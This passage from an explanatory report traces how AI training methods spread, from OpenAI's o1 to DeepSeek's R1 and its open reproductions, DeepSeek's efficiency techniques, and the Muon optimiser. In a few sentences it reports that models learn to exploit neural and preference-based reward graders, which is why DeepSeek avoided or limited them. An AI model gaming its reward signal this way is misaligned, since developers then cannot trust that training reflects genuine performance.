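Counts of papers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, at five leading AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped noticeably by 2024. It also finds that industry papers have documented their methods better than academic ones since 2018. One explanation it offers is that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research, which would mean that companies are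 holding back the commercially valuable work.

AI start-ups publish few research papers. A Chinese news article, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team of 317 private AI companies, each worth over $1 billion. The team counted papers on which a company's employee was the first or corresponding author. More than half the companies had none, and together the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had written five or more such papers. These figures understate how much the companies publish about their work, because the team did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now use to describe it.

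The companies are also cautious with outsiders who test their models. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, because the companies were worried about trade secrets.

Long delays before release, like GPT-4's, had become less common by the time Buck and Anders wrote, because competition pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Safety concerns could reverse that. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about releasing their newest models. If the companies hold such models back, rivals will wait longer to learn what is possible, which Google and DeepMind did not know before GPT-3.

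## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's o1 to open reproductions

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but never published the method behind it. Four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released models that did about as well as o1 on mathematics, and both companies described how they had trained their models. Other developers then tried to reproduce DeepSeek's model. The case is a better test of whether secrecy slows the spread of a method than GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper.

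### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers can improve it by training it on good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, this works especially well for mathematics and code, because their answers can be verified. The procedure has five steps:

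1. Give the model a problem with a known answer.
2. Have it write several attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. Use a program to give each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the program runs a set of tests.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat with new problems, thousands of times.

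The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If it gets the right answer more often when it checks its work, training rewards the attempts in which it does, and it checks its work more.

The fourth step needs a measure of how good each attempt was. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict rewards, and this second model is often about as large as the first. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model and compares the attempts with each other. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, define the "advantage" of attempt i, in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, as:

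Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

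Training then changes the weights to increase this quantity:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βD ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model writes attempt i, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the attempt was generated. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the right answer in the example earns no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Clipping and the penalty both prevent a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

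GRPO is convenient but probably not essential. When Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on a mathematics test, PPO did much worse with one setting at its default value, but nearly as well as GRPO after they tuned that setting.

### From Q* to o1 and its rivals

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By November 2023 | OpenAI has the work known as Q* |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases an early version, o1-preview |
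| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 17 December 2024 | Date of the o1 version that DeepSeek later used for comparison |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper |
| January 2025 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi k1.5 and a paper |
| September 2025 | *Nature* publishes a fuller version of the R1 paper |

Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy, from November 2023 to September 2024. The secrecy may have lasted longer, because Q* could have existed for some time before the press learned of it.

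OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics Olympiad. It also named the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning applied to the model's chain of thought. A passage that Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* adds that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. Rivals therefore knew that this general method worked and had reason to expect that more computation would help.

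OpenAI did not disclose the problems it trained o1 on, the rewards, the algorithm or the model's size, so outsiders had to guess. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* still relied on rumours that companies trained their reasoning models on synthetic examples of reasoning.

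DeepSeek released its first public reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. It came two months after o1-preview. The full R1 followed four months after OpenAI announced o1, and less than five weeks after the date of the o1 version that DeepSeek compared it with. The capability lag is therefore one to four months, depending on which version of o1 is used for comparison.

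OpenAI's secret lead was longer. If Q* already used essentially the same method as o1, which OpenAI has not confirmed, OpenAI had the method about a year before a rival released a model that used it. OpenAI may not have known it had this lead. Buck and Anders have heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

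DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the language model it had finished in 2024, and first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The rewards depended on the final answer and on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks.

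Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

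- It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it made by cleaning up R1-Zero's correct answers.
- It applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- It trained on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
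- It applied reinforcement learning again, this time adding rewards from models that predict which answers people prefer.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that preference-based rewards are easy to exploit, so DeepSeek could add them only after the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

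| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was close to o1 on contest mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek had plenty of checkable problems, and further behind on factual knowledge and practical coding. The AIME 2025 result is useful because DeepSeek finished R1 before the contest, so the model could not have memorised the answers. DeepSeek took its main scores for o1 from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from China.

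The *Nature* version disclosed the cost. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. With the chip time for preparing examples, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes earlier experiments on smaller models and the training of V3-Base, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Adding reasoning therefore cost about a twentieth as much as training the base model, so compute was a small obstacle for any company that already had a strong model.

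Moonshot, a separate team, built Kimi k1.5 with a similarly simple method. It reported a score of 77.5% on AIME 2024 and found that the method did not need a value model like PPO's, a search through many possible continuations, or a model that grades each step of the reasoning. Moonshot published the method but not the weights.

### Reproductions of R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 but kept its training data and many settings private. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys the projects that tried to fill in the missing parts. Some repeated the reinforcement learning, while others distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models, as DeepSeek had done.

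| Project | Developer | Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Berkeley researchers | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | Not comparable |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, 129,000 problems | 48% |
| DAPO | ByteDance | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, 17,000 problems | 50% |
| s1, version 1.1 | Stanford-led team | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation, 1,000 examples | 57% |
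| Open-R1 | Hugging Face | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Distillation, 94,000 problems | 37% |

The Qwen models come from Alibaba, and the number before the B is their size in billions of weights. None of these projects trained a model close to the size of R1, which has 671 billion weights, so the fair comparison is with DeepSeek's own experiments on small models. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B reached 47%, so Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched that result in February and March 2025, one to two months after R1's release.

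Following the paper was not enough for ByteDance, whose first attempt with GRPO scored only 30%. It closed the gap with four changes, one of which raised the limit on how much more likely a good answer could become in one update. In the later version of its paper, DeepSeek disclosed that R1's first round of reinforcement learning used ε = 10, a far looser limit than the usual 0.2 or so, and warned that a low value can harm performance. ByteDance had probably rediscovered part of a technique that DeepSeek left out of its January paper. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO, which is further evidence that GRPO was not the crucial ingredient.

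Distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning on models of the same size. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 with distillation, compared with 47% with reinforcement learning. Within about a hundred days, according to Zhang and colleagues, a project called Light-R1 had reached 73.0% with about 79,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and another called AM had reached 72.7% with 1.4 million. Open-R1's early result was weaker than the 55.5% scored by DeepSeek's own distilled model with 7 billion weights.

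Some of these projects were cheap. TinyZero appeared four days after R1, and its developers put the cost at under $30. The first version of s1, which learned from a Google model's reasoning, took 26 minutes to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The scores warrant some caution because only two of the distillation projects in the survey, Light-R1 and LIMO, reported properly removing test questions from their training data. Light-R1's developers found questions from MATH-500, a popular test, in several public collections. The projects also shared much of their material, so later teams did not have to start from nothing. For example, more than half of Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems came mainly from Open-R1's collection.

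### Why a $30 reproduction proves little

TinyZero showed that a small model could learn to check and revise its work on one kind of number puzzle. This does not mean that anyone could build R1 for $30, because most of R1's ability came from the model DeepSeek started with.

Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is under 2%, and the model learns nothing from most groups. DeepSeek saw this effect in its early experiments, where models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights did not improve meaningfully on AIME. The method began to work well only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights or more.

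A model's earlier training matters as well as its size. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics produces more correct attempts for the algorithm to reward.

Some of the reported gains may not depend on correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little from random rewards. Training probably made Qwen use a method it had already learned, such as working through problems in code. A reproduction that tests only Qwen models can therefore overstate how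 much its algorithm taught them.

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so s1 probably learned mainly to reason for longer using knowledge it already had. Distillation also requires an existing reasoning model to write the examples, so a developer trying to build the first such model could not have used it.

### Why rivals caught up within months

One explanation is that the idea was simple and most of it was already public. Researchers had published PPO in 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and DeepSeek had described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Many laboratories were also looking for a way to combine these techniques. The introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement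 learning that mastered Go as a "holy grail" for many laboratories.

DeepSeek may even have started before o1 appeared. Guo and colleagues mention that they experimented on Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1. The sentence could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch in September 2024, or only that Alibaba had released the model by then. If DeepSeek ran it first, it had found an early form of the method independently, and mainly learned from o1's announcement that the approach was worth a much larger effort.

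Although the idea was simple, nobody released a comparable model during the ten months when OpenAI was silent. Weak base models are probably part of the reason, since DeepSeek's small ones had failed and a laboratory with only weak models might have given up. Researchers also had more complicated ideas to try. DeepSeek spent time on models that grade each step of the reasoning, but abandoned them because steps are hard to define and the graders are easy to exploit. OpenAI's announcement gave rivals a reason to keep trying, although OpenAI did not say that rewarding only the final answer would work.

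A second explanation is distillation. Soon after R1's release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, alleged that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI raised a similar suspicion (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). DeepSeek told the referees for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers from those models, but said it had not added any on purpose.

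Those answers may have made V3-Base stronger, but they are unlikely to have taught it o1's way of reasoning. V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, and OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning hidden after the release. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure about DeepSeek's data, but that other laboratories' results suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Most of those reproductions started from Qwen models, whose training data is also private, so they support DeepSeek's account but don't prove it.

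The third possibility is a leak. Many people knew how o1 worked. OpenAI's list of contributors names seven leaders, 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, and a larger number of core contributors. One of the 21, Ilya Sutskever, had left the company four months before the announcement. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot received inside information. But a leak would be hard to rule out, because someone could pass on the most useful hint, that rewarding correct final answers is enough, in one sentence.

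The public literature and OpenAI's announcement seem sufficient to explain how two companies arrived at similar recipes in the same month. Both already had strong base models and experienced researchers. A leak or some distillation may still have saved them time.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A later advance allows a second measurement. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because a program cannot easily check whether they are correct, so R1's training method did not directly apply.

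In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their experimental models had each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The companies credited new work on reinforcement learning and more computation while the models were answering, but neither published a full method. The announcements were too close together for either company to have copied the other after seeing its result, although they may have shared ideas through publications, staff or gossip.

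The first open-weight model with a matching reported result was DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released on 27 November 2025, just over four months later. It solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades as rewards to train a second model to write proofs. It also rewarded the second model for assessing its own proofs honestly, so that it would look for mistakes and fix them before giving an answer.

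The match was less complete than it appears from the scores. DeepSeek tested DeepSeekMath-V2 after the problems and solutions had become public, and the model specialises in mathematics, whereas OpenAI and Google described theirs as general-purpose. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows when they first had the methods, so the four months measure the lag in capability, and their lead in developing the methods could have been longer.

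DeepSeek needed about four months in both cases, though a less capable follower would probably take longer.

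## Adoption of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques

DeepSeek followed OpenAI in developing reasoning models, but other developers have adopted DeepSeek's methods for making models cheaper to train and run. DeepSeek published these methods, so the delay in adoption came from the time other developers took to test each one and build it into a new model.

Many people first heard of the methods through DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 language model that became the base for R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's full training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Josephson points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on the more powerful H100.

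### How the techniques work

**Multi-head latent attention** saves memory when a model runs. To write each new token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it stores a key, which helps to determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Every layer of the model has many attention "heads", and in the original transformer each head stores its own keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the memory needed per token as:

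2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the original design would need 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4 megabytes, per token. DeepSeek instead stores 512 compressed numbers per layer, from which every head can reconstruct its keys and values, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. That takes (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes, which is 57 times less.

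The saving over actual competing models was smaller, because they already shared keys and values among groups of attention heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the key-value cache at 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 327 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 9 gigabytes, while Llama needs about 66, which is most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip.

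Using **many small experts** reduces computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, the design GPT-4 reportedly used, a router sends each token to a few of the sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. Earlier designs had fewer, larger experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 small experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token.

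**Load balancing without an extra loss** stops the router from overusing a few experts. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number added to the expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert was overused and rises by 0.001 if it was underused. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

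**8-bit training** stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the speed of computation. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, developers first rescale the numbers to fit. One unusually large number can then make the others round to zero. DeepSeek rescales the numbers in small groups, so a large number affects only its own group. It also keeps sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

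**Sparse attention** came later. Latent attention shrinks what the model stores about each token, but the model must still compare each token with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, later updated) describes how DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, learns which earlier tokens to attend to. A 100,000-token text involves about 5 billion comparisons if every earlier token is included. Limiting each token to, for example, 2,000 earlier ones would reduce that to about 200 million, plus the work of choosing them.

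### How soon others used them

Moonshot AI adopted several of these techniques at once in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights that it released in February 2025, two months after the DeepSeek-V3 report. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot built the model on a small version of DeepSeek-V3's design, including the balancing biases. Most of that design had been public longer, since DeepSeek had described the small experts and latent attention by May 2024.

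The publication dates in the table come from a catalogue in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), except the date for Muon, a training method described below. The gaps are upper limits, because another developer may have used a technique earlier.

| Technique | First publication | Use by another developer | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 13 |
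| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 9 |
| Balancing by bias | DeepSeek, August 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3's overall design, at full size | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | 7 |
| 8-bit training of language models | FP8-LM, October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 14 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
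| Muon | Keller Jordan and collaborators, late 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | A few |

DeepSeek also adopted techniques developed elsewhere. Barnett traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them. Even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

These gaps are longer than a competent team would need to get a method working. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two research groups that published ways to convert existing models to latent attention in February 2025. A large developer also has to decide that the method is worth using and then wait for its next big training run. A capability lag of about six months can therefore arise even when the leading developer hides nothing.

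By late 2026 balancing by bias had become common, though not universal. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, compared the published recipes of recent open-weight models:

| Model | Developer | Load balancing | Main training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Bias and penalty | Muon |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Bias, with a different update rule | Muon |
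| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | Bias and penalty | Muon |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Xiaomi | Bias | AdamW, then a variant of Muon |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | Penalty | Muon, except for the router |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Bias and penalty | AdamW |

### What other developers changed or rejected

Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has just over a trillion weights, closely follows DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Both models have 61 layers and use eight routed experts per token. But Moonshot ran its own experiments before settling the details, and *Kimi K2* (2025) explains several differences from DeepSeek-V3.

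Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 because it found in tests that adding experts improved the model even when the computation per token stayed the same. It also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 heads would have reduced the loss by only 0.5–1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

Moonshot rejected DualPipe, DeepSeek's way of scheduling work across many chips. When developers split a model's layers among chips, some chips sit idle waiting for results from others. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends of the chain so that chips can compute while they exchange results, but it requires two copies of the weights. Moonshot judged that this would take too much memory for a trillion-weight model and used an older schedule instead. It kept that schedule for the next version, according to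 the technical notes in *Kimi K2.5*.

Moonshot did not adopt 8-bit computation either. It stored some intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory but calculated at higher precision, because it had seen signs in preliminary tests that 8-bit computation might make the model worse. DeepSeek's version also relied on workarounds for a particular chip, the H800, whose hardware for 8-bit multiplication keeps only about 14 bits when adding up results. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed the problem by moving partial sums to more precise hardware at regular intervals. A developer working from the published description would still need engineers who could program chips at this level.

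Kimi K3 keeps the balancing biases but updates them differently, because a fixed step can adapt too slowly or overshoot. Since methods can need such adjustments, a published method is more useful to developers that can afford trial runs to find out which parts suit their own models. Poorer developers have to copy it without testing it first.

### Muon, from speed contests to trillion-weight models

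Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training data. It began outside any large laboratory, in the NanoGPT speedruns, contests in which Keller Jordan and other enthusiasts competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, reports that training in the speedruns was 35% faster with Muon than with AdamW, then the standard optimiser.

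AdamW adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon works on a whole matrix (a rectangular table of weights) at once. The raw change to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. This prevents training from concentrating on a few dominant patterns. To do this cheaply, Muon first scales the change down and then applies the following formula five times, where s is the strength of the change in one direction:

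s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For a weak direction, s rises from 0.1 to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Later rounds keep it near 1.

When Moonshot first tried Muon on larger models with more data, its advantage over AdamW shrank and some weights grew too large. Liu and colleagues fixed this by pulling all weights slightly towards zero at each step, as developers already did with AdamW, and by scaling each matrix's update according to its shape. In tests on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights, Muon then matched AdamW with about 52% of the compute.

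Moonshot also trained a second copy of Moonlight with AdamW, and Muon's advantage in that comparison was less uniform. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on a coding test against the AdamW version's 29.3, but only 60.4 against 60.2 on a broad test of knowledge, and it did slightly worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues' fitted curves imply that Muon's advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows, though the curves' exponents (0.052 and 0.054) are too close to support much extrapolation.

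Other researchers examined Muon within two months of Moonlight. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) estimated Muon's computing overhead for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. In theory it was only 0.5%, but Moonshot's software would have made many chips repeat the same calculations.

While developing Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a trial model with 53 billion weights. Its attention scores, which determine how much one token attends to another, rose above 1,000, a level that often destabilises training. A common remedy rescales keys directly, but Moonshot could not use it because latent attention never computes its keys in full when the model runs. Moonshot instead developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce the scores whenever a head's largest score exceeds 100. If that score is 400, the method halves both the query weights and the key weights, which divides the score by four. Moonshot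 then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

In less than a year, Muon went from a hobbyist contest to a trillion-parameter model. According to PyTorch, Zhipu AI also used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but had switched to Muon by V4. The original inventors' work was public, but it took a company with many chips to find and fix the problems that appeared at larger sizes.

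Combining Muon with DeepSeek's balancing method also causes uneven use of experts. In Hernanz's small models, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received four to seven times its fair share of tokens early in training. Developers disagree about whether to train the router with Muon. Alibaba chose not to because Muon made the router unstable early on and brought no significant benefit later, whereas Hernanz's results slightly favour using it.

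Whether Muon is better than AdamW also depends on the size of the model. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on Nvidia models with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW was ahead on small language models in actual training time, because the calculations done by the standard version of Muon took up more than half of that time.

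Claims about refinements to Muon need particular caution. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared one refinement with ordinary Muon. When both used the same settings, the refinement appeared to save a third of the compute. After Xin tuned each separately, the saving was only about 3%, although it grew with model size. Followers therefore have to use some of their own compute to check which published improvements are real.

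### What closed laboratories already had

Companies that keep their methods private may have had some of these techniques before DeepSeek published them. If SemiAnalysis was right about GPT-4, OpenAI was using a mixture of experts by 2022, though with far fewer and larger experts than DeepSeek's. Little is publicly known about whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had anything equivalent to latent attention or bias-based load balancing.

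In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. He guesses, in a passage of his essay quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were making training about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a result that cost $20 million at the start of 2024 would cost $5 million a year later, close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

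Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure because it would compound to a gain of about 16,000 times over seven years. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the larger cluster runs at 40% of its maximum speed instead of 60%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, someone might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the company is only getting the usual performance from the chips it bought. Byrnes puts the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at about twofold, or perhaps threefold with DeepSeek's refinements.

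Amodei's argument concerns total cost. Even if he is right about the trend, closed laboratories could have reached similar costs with different techniques. He also had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor's achievement. His argument makes it plausible that DeepSeek had rediscovered techniques its rivals were keeping secret, but it doesn't show that they had any particular one.

### Discovery on a small budget

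Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compiled his catalogue to find out how much compute it takes to develop such techniques. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he consulted the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

The compute needed to develop these innovations varied widely. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's work on latent attention used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the compute of GPT-3's training run. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and their inventors did not have to train a full model to check the result.

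Barnett then asked which innovations their inventors could have developed under a strict limit on computing power. About half would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips, which many university groups could afford, would also have allowed about half.

The catalogue probably understates the compute needed for discovery, since it omits failed experiments and much of the later work that showed the methods held up in large models. But researchers with less compute might have found more efficient ways to run their tests. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, more than most small groups have but far fewer than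 a leading developer uses to train a model.

Barnett's method counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much difference it made. Gundlach and colleagues measured the size of the gains and found that most of the measured progress came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits both grow with scale. Byrnes illustrates the effect of scale with a company that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then only buys more chips. If the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times larger at 2025 scale, the company appears to have made a further tenfold algorithmic gain without improving its algorithms.

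Josephson's experiments support the same conclusion. In a model with 165 million weights, three techniques that work at any size together cut compute about 3.5-fold, whereas he estimates that the transformer cuts it 10- to 50-fold at large scale. He reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 GPUs.

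These results are compatible with Barnett's. A small developer has a reasonable chance of finding an important technique, but usually can't exploit it fully. For example, Muon's inventors could show that it worked on a small model, but Moonshot was able to use it to train a trillion-parameter model.

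## How many months followers trail the leaders

Most statistics on spread measure capability lag, because release dates and test scores are public. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about three to ten months, partly because they define the lag differently. None of them directly measures how fast methods spread.

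### Computing a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are four of the scores from May 2026:

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

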